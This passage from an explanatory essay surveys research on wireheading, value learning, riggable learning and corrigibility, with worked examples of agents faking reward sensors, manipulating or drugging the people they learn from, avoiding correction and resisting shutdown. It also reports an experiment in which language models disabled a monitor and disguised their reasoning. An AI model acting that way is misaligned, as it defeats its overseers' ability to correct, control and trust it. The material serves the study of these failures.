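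The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for 1/2 of its size, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If breaking off means death, always taking action 2 is worth

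2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent prefers action 1. Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent assumes that rewards continue at the lowest possible level after the break. The only possible rewards in this example are 1 and 2, so the lowest level is 1. That adds another 2/3, and always taking action 2 comes to 4/3. The agent now prefers it.

If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward and the interpretations are equivalent. This is the standard case, which may be why the question received so little attention while researchers studied only reward.

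The question matters more when U concerns the world, because the museum's door can stay locked after the robot has stopped observing it. If U gives 1 to a history that breaks off with the door locked, the robot has little reason to protect itself once it has turned the key. If U gives 0 to every history that breaks off, the robot needs to survive until morning, so it has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

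The ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage. Under it, if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative U from below, a program can also approximate the best achievable expected utility from below. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to normalize the probabilities instead. They call their analysis exploratory.

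### Deciding what the function should contain

*Embedded Agency* says that an advanced reinforcement learner works against every strategy we try to stop it from wireheading, and that the problem vanishes with an observation-utility agent. The second claim is too generous unless the utility function U is already good, because Dewey's reply about sensors requires so much of U. The essay also says that specifying U remains a problem.

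A designer who doubts U could have the agent optimize less hard. *Embedded Agency* describes a *quantilizer*, which starts from a trusted distribution over actions, perhaps based on what people normally do. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the top fraction, f. If U is off by at most c on average over the trusted distribution, then it overestimates the value of the chosen action by at most c/f on average. With an average error of 0.001 and a choice from the top 1%, the bound is 0.1. Choosing from the top 0.1% would probably score higher on U, but it would raise the bound to 1, which gives no protection if U runs from 0 to 1.

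Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate the error. The agent also has no reason to remain a quantilizer when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Choosing the best action scores higher under its own U than choosing at random from the top 1%, so this caution is vulnerable in the same way as exploration.

A designer who can't list everything that people care about might instead define U so that a future scores well if it satisfies people's preferences. The agent would then have to identify people in its model of the world, and *Embedded Agency* warns that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. For example, an agent that counted any smiling face as a satisfied person could fill the museum with posters of smiling faces.

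Even an agent that identified people perfectly could change what they want. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Those preferences are easy to satisfy, so an agent that evaluates each future by the preferences people would have in it has a reason to hand out the drug. The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake with its own utility function. U could instead refer to people's current preferences, just as a realistic agent refers to its current utility function. The agent would then refuse to hand out the drug, but it would also hold people to preferences that they might later have good reasons to give up.

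## Agents that learn what to value

Dewey's third formula is meant for a designer who can't write down a satisfactory utility function in advance. Instead of one function, the designer gives the agent a pool of candidates and a rule, P(U | H), for how probable it is that each candidate U is the right one, given a complete history H. The agent then scores an action a by

Σ ξ(H | h, a) · [ Σ P(U | H) · U(H) ]

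The outer sum runs over complete histories, as for the observation-utility agent, and the inner sum runs over the pool. For each possible future, the agent works out what evidence about values it would have by the end, weights the candidates by that evidence, and scores the future with the weighted average. Dewey called an agent that chooses its actions this way a value learner.

The museum that didn't plan for fire could give its robot two candidate goals, one to keep the door locked at all times and one to have it open during a fire. A simple rule would put all the weight on whichever goal the staff endorse. The staff could then switch the robot on before deciding which goal to endorse, and the robot could treat a correction as evidence about its goal rather than as a threat to it.

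In a wiki article on the same idea, Dewey listed what the designer still has to supply, including a way to represent the pool, a way to calculate the probabilities, and a decision about what makes a function "correct", which might mean that it is true or only that people believe it. The candidates also need a common scale. If one candidate's highest-rated outcome scores 1,000 and the other's scores 1, the first candidate will dominate the agent's choices even with only a 1% chance of being right, because 0.01 · 1,000 is more than 0.99 · 1.

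### Judging the future by later beliefs

The most important detail in the formula is that P(U | H) depends on the whole future history, not just the history so far. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The customer is either at home or at work. The drone thinks both are equally likely, and it can find out which is true by accepting a small penalty.

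Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1 and asking the customer subtracts 0.1. Under Dewey's formula, a future in which the customer answers "home" and the drone goes home is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because by then the home function has all the weight. The same is true of "work". Guessing is worth only 0.5, so the drone asks. If the drone instead scored every future with its present beliefs, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5, even after the customer had told it where to go. Asking would then be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the drone would guess.

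An agent that scores its future actions by its present beliefs about what is valuable can have a reason to avoid asking questions. *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that is equally unsure whether it should give people cake or kill them. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which is right. By its present beliefs, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up doing either, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead scored its actions by the beliefs it would have after hearing the answer, the cake would be worth 1 and the deaths 3. Asking would then be worth 2 on average, and the agent would ask.

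*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent that updated its weights at every step but always planned with the current ones would also try not to learn, because learning would lead its later selves to pursue different goals.

Dewey's agent avoids this because its goal doesn't really change. Once the designer has fixed the pool and the rule, the part of the formula in brackets depends only on H. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that this part is then an ordinary utility function on histories. The value learner is an observation-utility agent whose U has this form. Like any such agent, it has no reason to rewrite its goal, but it will seek histories in which a flaw in P(U | H) raises its utility.

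Because the formula works with histories, it can also misvalue futures that the agent doesn't fully observe. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, criticizes Dewey for not distinguishing between worlds that look the same to the agent. Suppose the drone hands the sandwich to a courier who knows where the customer is, and never learns where it went. The sandwich will reach the right place, so the plan should be worth 1. But given only the drone's history, there is a 50% chance that the sandwich went home and a 50% chance that home was right. The formula multiplies these, does the same for work, and adds the results to get 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Armstrong's version sums over worlds instead of histories, so it values the plan at 1.

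A real machine can't plan to the end of its life either. *Value learners & wireheading* notes that an agent that looks only N steps ahead would want its next self to look N − 1 steps ahead, and the one after that N − 2, so that they all work towards the same moment. A value learner with a limited planning horizon might therefore interfere with its own later decisions even if its rule for learning values were perfect.

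### What learning about values is worth

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that, under certain conditions, refining one's values before acting always helps on average. This theorem seems to support value learners.

In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, the arborist treats "divide the orange" as a single option worth, say, 5, but then realizes that it covers two options, taking the seeds or taking the rind. If the seeds turn out to be worth 8 and the rind 2, the arborist can take the seeds and get 8 instead of an average of 5. The proof generalizes this comparison, using the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average and is greater whenever the numbers differ.

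The theorem has three main premises. Reflection must use no time or other resources, there must be some chance that the finer options differ in value, and the agent's present valuation of an option must equal the valuation it expects to have, on average, after reflecting. London and Mohseni relax the first by showing that, when each refinement yields less than the one before, an agent should continue until the expected gain is no longer worth the resources used. The theorem depends mostly on the last premise, which they call the refinement reflection principle. If the arborist expected reflection to reveal that the seeds were worth 4 and the rind 2, the best option afterwards would be worth 4, less than the 5 the arborist started with, and an agent that compared these numbers would prefer not to reflect.

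London and Mohseni's result concerns an agent that divides its options more finely and then values the parts, whereas a value learner like Dewey's tries to infer which of several utility functions is right. They draw this distinction themselves when they compare their work with earlier models of learning about an unknown value.

An older theorem, which I. J. Good published in 1967, is closer to the drone's situation. Under its conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni note that one of these conditions is that the agent's choice of action doesn't affect the facts the evidence is about. The drone meets this condition because asking where the customer is doesn't move the customer. A value learner in general meets it only if its actions can't affect which utility function counts as right, and both Dewey's formula and the reflection principle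 leave it to the designer to ensure this.

### Whether the agent can steer its own beliefs

Dewey addressed the worry in a footnote, arguing that an agent that obeys the axioms of probability can't purposely shift what it expects to believe about the right utility function. Armstrong gives a short proof of the fact behind this. If the agent asks a question and the answer is yes or no, its average belief in U afterwards is

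P(U | yes) · P(yes) + P(U | no) · P(no) = P(U and yes) + P(U and no) = P(U)

If the drone is 60% sure that the customer is at home, asking will make it certain either way. But it sees only a 60% chance of learning that the customer is home, so its later belief will still average 60%. Armstrong calls the corresponding requirement for values "conservation of expected ethics".

The proof uses a single probability distribution, but Dewey's formula contains two. The mixture ξ predicts what the agent will observe, and the rule P(U | H) turns observations into beliefs about values. A designer can specify them separately, and each can satisfy the probability axioms on its own. For any one plan, they combine into a consistent set of beliefs, in which the average later belief equals the present one. But the axioms don't require that present belief to be the same for every plan, so by choosing its plan,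 the agent may be able to choose what it will come to believe.

This happens in a second version of the cake problem. The agent uses Dewey's formula, and its rule puts all the weight on whatever the programmer says, or splits it equally if the programmer says nothing. The agent has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the rule leaves the weights at 50% each, and three deaths are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask, even though it knows what the answer would be. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to get the answer.

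The fault is in the hand-written rule, which takes account of the programmer's words but not of the agent's knowledge of what the programmer would say. If the rule included that knowledge, the agent would be certain of "cake" whether or not it asked. Dewey concedes in a wiki article that the formula is vulnerable if the agent's actions can change the expected future probability of a utility function.

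Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give an exact test for whether a rule agrees with the agent's predictions. It must be possible to assign each environment ν its own probabilities P(U | ν) so that, for every complete history,

P(U | H) = Σ w(ν | H) · P(U | ν)

Here w(ν | H) is the weight of ν after the agent has seen H. Which function is right then depends only on which environment the agent is in, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. The agent's actions drop out of its average later belief, so it has nothing to steer. When the agent can change the expected result of its learning by choosing its actions, the learning is *influenceable*. (Armstrong and colleagues call this "riggable", and use "influenceable" more broadly for any rule that fails the test.)

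Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of the first parent they ask. If the parents are sure to agree, the rule passes the test, because asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the rule fails, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask instead of learning which career is right.

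Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world and trained agents in it by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. One square holds money, worth 10 under the banker function, and another holds a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both functions. An agent that asks neither parent keeps a weight of 50% on each function.

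When the parents disagree, the agent could walk straight to the money in one move, but under its rule that plan scores only 0.5 · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It learns to visit the mother first, which takes five moves in all and scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The agent gains no information from the detour and loses 0.4 whichever function is right.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learns to ask neither of them. Asking would leave it with a function under which it could earn less than 1, so it goes straight to the money and scores itself 4.9. Under the doctor function, which both parents would have endorsed, it earns −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. These agents had only 36 possible states, counting both position and beliefs, so the failure doesn't require anything like AIXI's computing power.

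### Losing at chess to earn a reward

The agents described so far choose which questions to ask, but a value learner may also be able to fake the answers. Everitt and Hutter study an agent that learns its utility function from a reward signal. The agent assumes that the reward it receives is the true utility of its current state, so it rules out every candidate utility function that gives that state a different value. They work with the simplest case, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward.

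In one example, a chess-playing agent has two candidate utility functions. "Winning is good" has a prior probability of 2/3 and is the correct one, while "losing is good" has a prior probability of 1/3. The agent can leave the board in a neutral position or lose on purpose, and it can alter its reward sensor however it likes. Both functions assign 0 to a neutral position. For a loss, "winning is good" assigns −1 and "losing is good" assigns 1.

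If the agent loses and leaves the sensor alone, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3, which would prove that winning is good, and a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, which would prove that losing is good. The plan's value is 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3. If the agent loses and sets the sensor to read 1, it is sure to receive a reward of 1. Only "losing is good" gives a loss the value 1, so Bayes' rule gives

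P(losing is good | loss, reward 1) = (1/3 · 1) / (2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1) = 1

The agent will be certain that losing is good, and it will have lost, so the plan is worth 1.

| Plan | Average later belief in "losing is good" | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, honest sensor | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent chooses the last plan, which is worth −1 under the right function. With an honest sensor, its average later belief stays at 1/3, as it should according to Dewey's footnote. Faking the reward raises that average to 1, because two parts of the agent treat the sensor inconsistently. The part that predicts observations assigns probability 1 to a reading of 1. The rule for learning values still assigns that reading only a 1/3 chance after a loss, and therefore counts it as strong evidence.

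The trick works only if the agent loses. Both candidates value a neutral board at 0, so a fake reward of 1 there would fit neither of them and would not change the position's value. A reward maximizer values only the reading, so it would do equally well by faking it without losing.

This difference disappears when the pool is rich enough. Everitt and Hutter prove a lemma that a value learner of this kind, with no limits on its actions, has exactly the same value function as a reward maximizer. After the agent reaches a state and receives a reward r, the only candidates left are those that give that state the value r. Their weighted average for the state is therefore r too, whatever the prior was:

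Σ P(U | state, r) · U(state) = r

Replacing the inner sum with r turns the value learner's formula into the reward maximizer's. The calculation divides by the total prior weight of the surviving candidates, so it is defined only if at least one survives. None survives when a reward is faked on a neutral chessboard. But a designer who doesn't know what people value has reason to include a wide variety of candidates, and some of them will then fit almost any reward in almost any state.

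So an agent can be uncertain about its values, update on evidence by Bayes' rule and care only about the state of the world, and still behave exactly like an agent that wants a high reading. It takes a high reading as proof that the world is good, and it can produce that proof at will, even though it doesn't value the reading itself. Everitt and Hutter use the lemma to motivate a version of the agent restricted to certain actions.

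### Learning from what people do

A designer could drop the reward signal and have the agent learn from people's behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches a person and infers which utility function would explain what they do. In one form of *apprenticeship learning*, it asks the person what to do. Everitt and Hutter show that both fit their framework if the person's action or advice replaces the reward, and the rule gives the probability that someone with utility function U would act or advise that way. They conclude that both can fail in the same way, because the evidence still reaches the agent through a channel it may be able to control.

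Here the agent can tamper with the person as well as with its own sensors. Armstrong notes that it could, for example, choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, phrase a question to get the answer it wants, or use bribes and threats. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing a design by imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has positive expected utility for the agent, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only task is to pick out pictures of the digit 9.

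Researchers have disagreed about whether a sensible design would ever fail this test. In the discussion of Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the usual Bayesian approach passes. It treats people's preferences as hidden facts settled before the agent's first action, and what people say and do as effects of those facts. Manipulating someone changes what they say but not the facts, so the agent gains nothing by it. Christiano could think of only two ways to go wrong, and doubted that designers would do either: directly specifying how the agent should update on its observations, or building a model in which the agent's actions cause people's preferences. Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning do fail the test, and that no one had yet proposed a decent Bayesian one.

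Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, gave an example that supports Christiano. An agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. If they do, giving it to them is worth 5, and if they don't, −5. Afterwards the person will say whether they like it, and the agent believes that they will answer correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving the heroin has an expected value of 0.4 · 5 − 0.6 · 5 = −1, and the agent doesn't expect it to make the answer more informative, so it doesn't give it. The model is wrong, because heroin changes what people say about heroin. But the agent plans with the same wrong model, so it doesn't foresee that the drug would make the person say "yes".

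That protection depends on the agent using the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. Suppose the agent's predictions improve with experience, and it learns that 95% of people who have been given heroin say they like it. If its rule for interpreting answers doesn't change, a "yes" still raises its belief that the person likes heroin from 40% to about 73%, and a "no" lowers it to about 14%. The agent now expects its belief after giving the drug to average about 70%, which makes the plan worth about 0.7 · 5 − 0.3 · 5 = 2. Withholding the drug is worth 0, so the agent gives it.

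Christiano could fairly answer that this agent is no longer a proper Bayesian, since its two parts contradict each other. But engineers could easily build such an agent by accident. They have plenty of data for improving its predictions of what people will say, because they can check each prediction against what people do say. They have no comparable way to check what an answer reveals about someone's values, so that part of the agent is more likely to stay as its designers first wrote it.

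## Ways to stop a value learner from shaping its own evidence

A value learner that fakes its rewards, avoids a question or drugs the person it is learning from can predict which way its action will push its beliefs about values, and it acts for that reason. Armstrong proposed ruling this out with the principle he called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate utility function U and every action a,

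average of P(U) after a = P(U) now

The agent can still learn from the answers it gets, but it must not take an action, such as fixing a reward sensor at 1, that it knows will move its belief in a particular direction.

Armstrong found that the principle isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent that considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths knows it can produce three of one but only one of the other. It will learn which is easier before it acts, but for now the odds are even. It plans to produce three of the easier thing, which it values at 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to tell it that the harder option is the moral one, listening would lead it to produce one of the harder thing, worth 1, so it refuses to listen. Listening would not have changed its average belief in either function, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder, so the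 agent avoids learning without violating the principle.

Armstrong's remedy is to apply the principle separately under every possible fact h:

average of P(U | h) after a = P(U | h) now

Given that deaths are easy, listening would lower the agent's belief in the death function from 50% to 0. Under the stricter principle, an agent that already knows what it would hear must already have lowered its belief, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen.

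An agent of this kind doesn't avoid learning about values, but it seeks to learn about them only when that would improve its decisions. A designer could add a bonus for learning, but the agent might then avoid anyone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because a contradiction would make it lose some of what it had learned. Armstrong gave no example of an agent that satisfies the stricter principle, and wondered whether the principle was too strong to be useful.

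### A rule that compares two predictions

The consistency-preserving agent in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* turns a version of the principle into a check that a program could run. Like the chess agent that lost on purpose, it learns its utility function from a reward signal, and it has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, predicts which state s an action will lead to and which reward r the agent will observe there. The second, C, gives the probability of each candidate utility function, and therefore of each reward that an honest sensor would show:

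C(r | s) = Σ C(U), summed over the candidates for which U(s) = r

The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

Tampering with the sensor usually breaks this equality, because B accounts for the tampering and C does not. The program only has to query the two distributions, so the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world.

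The chess agent gives "winning is good" a probability of 2/3 and "losing is good" a probability of 1/3. Under the rule, its options are as follows:

| Plan | Probability of reward 1 under B | Probability of reward 1 under C | Permitted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Neutral board, sensor set to 1 | 1 | 0 | No | |
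| Lose, sensor set to 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | |

Without the rule, the agent chose the last plan. With it, the agent leaves the board neutral, because 0 is better than −1/3.

The general proof is short. Once the agent has reached state s, its average later belief in U is

Σ B(r | s) · C(U | s, r) = Σ B(r | s) · C(U) · C(r | s, U) / C(r | s)

where the sums run over all rewards r. The rule makes B(r | s) equal to C(r | s), so the two cancel. This leaves C(U) times the sum of C(r | s, U) over all rewards, which is 1. The average later belief is therefore the prior, C(U), as conservation of expected ethics requires. Substituting this into the value learner's formula gives

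V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · Σ C(U) · U(s)

The agent no longer uses the observed reward to compare actions. It compares them by the states they lead to, so a high observed reward has no value of its own. The agent can still learn from the reward after receiving it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look gives you no evidence about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk does. Tampering would be like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

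They also tested the agent in a toy world of 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could be honest, reverse the sign of every reward, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could go straight to any state. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the consistency-preserving agent's rule permitted only states with an honest sensor. The experiment confirms that the calculation works in a program, but it is weak evidence about harder worlds because the agent knew exactly what each action would do.

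### What the rule takes for granted

The prior C must agree with the reward predictions in B whenever the sensor works, or the rule will forbid actions that leave the sensor working. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from B, using states in which the designer is sure that the sensor works. If the agent predicts that losing in such a state would bring a reward of −1 with probability 2/3, then "winning is good" must have a prior of 2/3. A neutral board would not help set this prior, because both candidates value it at 0. The number of states needed is at least the number of candidates divided by the number of reward levels. The toy world had ten candidates and seven levels, and two well-chosen states were enough. With a million candidates and the same seven levels, the designer would need over 140,000 states.

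The rule also requires exact equality in every state that has any chance of occurring. It forbids an action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming the sensor at 1, and for a real machine that could exclude every action. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether approximate equality would be enough. For a single step, a small tolerance should do little harm. If rewards run from −1 to 1 and a plan is allowed to shift at most 1% of the probability from one reward to another, the agent can gain at most 0.02 by tampering. But the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and an agent that acts a million times might collect many such gains.

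Some dishonest sensors pass the check. On a neutral board, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the reading that C predicts. If the two chess functions were equally probable, a sensor that reversed every sign would pass after a loss too, and the agent would take each reward as evidence for the wrong function. Everitt and Hutter say that both sensors pass in their example, but this is true only on the neutral board. After a loss, the reversed sensor shows 1 with probability 2/3, while C assigns that reading a probability of 1/3. Under the theorem, the agent has no reason to choose a dishonest sensor that passes the check. Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't end up with one by accident, because tampering normally takes deliberate effort, but they point out that someone else could still tamper with the sensor.

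The candidates might include the delusional function, which returns whatever the sensor shows and so rates a faked reward as highly as a real one. Evidence from an accurate sensor can't separate this function from the correct one, because the two agree whenever the sensor is accurate. If the designer leaves out the correct function, the delusional one could end up with all the weight. B and C would then both give a faked reward of 1 a probability of 1, and the rule would permit the fake. The designer could admit only candidates that ignore the state of the sensor, but that requires finding the sensor in the agent's model, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter add that delusional functions may start with too little weight to matter.

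They expect the rule could also be adapted to agents that learn from what people say and do. It would have stopped the agent that gave someone heroin, because that agent's rule for interpreting answers implied a 44% chance that the person would say they liked heroin, while the agent predicted a 95% chance once the person had taken it. The same check could also block a helpful action. If telling the person about addiction would lower the chance of a "yes" to 20%, the agent would be forbidden to tell them, unless its rule for interpreting answers accounts for informed people answering differently.

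### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues extended the analysis from one step to a whole lifetime. They call the child who can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask a *riggable* learner. Unriggable learning satisfies the first version of Armstrong's principle, and *uninfluenceable* learning also meets their stricter condition that the right utility function depends only on the environment.

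A riggable learner may choose a plan that is certain to be worse than another under every function it is considering, as the grid-world agent did when it made a detour to hear the mother say "banker". In a simpler version, asking the father gets the child 10 under the banker function and 1 under the doctor function, while asking the mother gets it 9 and 0. The child still asks the mother, because it expects her to say "banker" and so scores that plan at 9 under the banker function. It expects the father to say "doctor", so it scores asking him at 1 under the doctor function.

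Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable learner, some relabeling of the candidate functions would lead it to make one. So a riggable learner that has made no such sacrifice has avoided it only because of how its candidate functions happen to assign value.

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. If it plays white, its utility will be 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its utility will be 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, it can swap the two utility functions without changing which side it will play. Each function is 50% likely to become the agent's with or without the swap, so the learning is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent will want its own side to lose. If it would win half its games when trying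 to win, it expects a utility of about 0.5 without the swap and nearly 1 with it, because losing on purpose is easy. Armstrong's stricter principle from 2015 would rule out the swap because, given that the coin will make the agent white, the swap changes its belief in "white should win" from 1 to 0.

A version of the parents' example in their grid world has the same weakness. The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, so the agent can't steer the result by choosing whom to ask. It asks the father because he is closer, and it expects to score 5.2. If the mother's answer is correct, its true average is only 2.45, because when the parents disagree it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. An agent that learned only from the mother would average 5.0. However, the first agent's rule treats the parents as equally authoritative, so its behavior is acceptable if the designer intended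 that.

The theorem connecting the two properties offers limited reassurance. Every unriggable learner behaves identically to some uninfluenceable one if enough environments and some strange utility functions are allowed. When both parents would say "banker", the right function in the equivalent learner is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. When they disagree, it is an equal mixture of the two functions. If the mother says "banker", these cases are equally likely, and they average out to exactly the banker function. The equivalent learner makes the same choices, but it is uninfluenceable with respect to functions that nobody would have chosen.

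Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent tries to work out what it would have learned by following that policy. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever function someone writes down in an hour could write the note itself. If it must instead maximize the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging a note gives it no information about that function. In the grid world, the default was to go and ask the mother. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual learner went straight to the stethoscope, while the ordinary learner avoided asking and went for the money.

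This requires the designer to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the agent learns by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can't exploit.

### What each design requires of the designer

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares several designs using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to the quantity it maximizes. Designers can break the chain by having the agent judge the future with its current reward function, or by tying its objective to a fact it can't affect.

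The paper illustrates the designs in a grid world where the agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the function so that it rewards diamonds and penalizes rocks. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards directly.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid | What the designer must supply |
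|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | Makes both objects pay and collects both | A reward process the agent can't reach |
| Present function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | A function that is right from the start |
| Present function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | People who will notice errors and correct them |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | A model of how the user's input relates to what the user wants |
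| Counterfactual learning | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | A safe default policy and a way to learn what would have happened under it |

The second design is the realistic agent that refuses to let anyone change its goal. The third plans as though its present function would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to protect or change that function. This holds only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world without regard to what the function itself will be later.

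Direct learning is the Bayesian approach that Christiano defended. Because the agent never observes people's preferences, the designer has to specify how people's behaviour relates to those preferences. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but that assumption doesn't hold for data that the agent has tampered with.

Counterfactual learning avoids this because an agent can learn from experience how people issue corrections. But the agent may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the museum robot's default policy is to stay in a cupboard, and the staff discover the problem with fires only when the robot keeps the door locked during a drill. If it had stayed in the cupboard, they would never have found the mistake, so the robot has no reason to accept their correction.

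The paper suggests combining the approaches. An agent could use direct or counterfactual learning but ignore the possibility that someone will later change its learning process. It would then have no reason to prevent the change, and the staff could replace a process that was causing trouble.

Neither kind of learning removes the agent's desire for information, and an agent that badly wants to know what someone prefers might interrogate them by force. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a subtler danger in games where an assistant has to learn what a person wants while helping them. For example, if a review says that one of two machines is broken, the person will choose the other whatever their tastes, so the assistant might hide the review to learn which they prefer. The paper proves that in some of these games, when the person simply chooses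 what looks best, the two can do as well as possible only if the assistant interferes with what the person observes. If they can communicate freely in both directions, there is an optimal solution without interference.

All the designs in the table also assume that the reward function receives accurate information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The paper's main remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly even after the agent's model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old interpretation would encourage the opposite behaviour.

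*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* supports breaking the causal chain with an experiment in which models answered a question and then graded their own answer. When the grade was the reward, the reward rose to nearly the maximum while accuracy stayed low. In a comparison condition, models still graded themselves, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Any grade inflation found only in the first condition must therefore come from control over the reward, not from self-grading itself.

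### Accepting corrections without seeking them

A designer might give up on having the agent seek out its values and ask only that it not interfere when people change them. Armstrong proposed this in 2015 too. When an agent with utility function u receives a signal to switch to v, its utility becomes

v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

If the museum's robot expects a total of 10 under its present goal and 4 under the new one, its expected utility after the switch is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. It gains nothing by blocking the signal or provoking it. The compensation also removes any concern for the goal it will have later. A robot that will be told at noon to protect the paintings would still use them to barricade the door at 11:59 if that served its present goal. It also has no reason to maintain the equipment that delivers the signal.

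Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, reaches a similar result in a different way. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost. Its new goal then scores each action by

(value under the original goal if the agent refuses updates) + (a small bonus for accepting them)

In Hudson's example, an agent heading for a target may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Say the direct route is worth 6 if the agent refuses to shut down and 3 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 4 either way. Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent presses the button, because 4 is more than 3. Under the transformed goal with a bonus of 0.1, going directly is worth 6 with refusal and 6.1 with acceptance, and the detour is worth at most 4.1, so the agent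 goes directly and accepts.

The score already includes the long-term value of each action, so the agent maximizes only the score of its next action. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and loses no value under the original goal before the first update request. The proof requires that the original goal places no value on staying unchanged and that the world responds the same way whichever goal the agent has. The transformation should also remove the reason to manipulate whoever decides on updates, because the agent scores every action as if it would refuse updates. But it doesn't penalize sabotage that loses the agent no value, so Hudson advises making sure the agent would lose at least a little value by disrupting the update channel.

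In an experiment with three language models, the only way to complete some coding tasks was to exploit the tests that checked the code. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When told to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal to them instead, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92.2% of the tasks, as expected, since the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the results may partly reflect how well the models follow instructions. Training on the transformed goal would be a stronger test.

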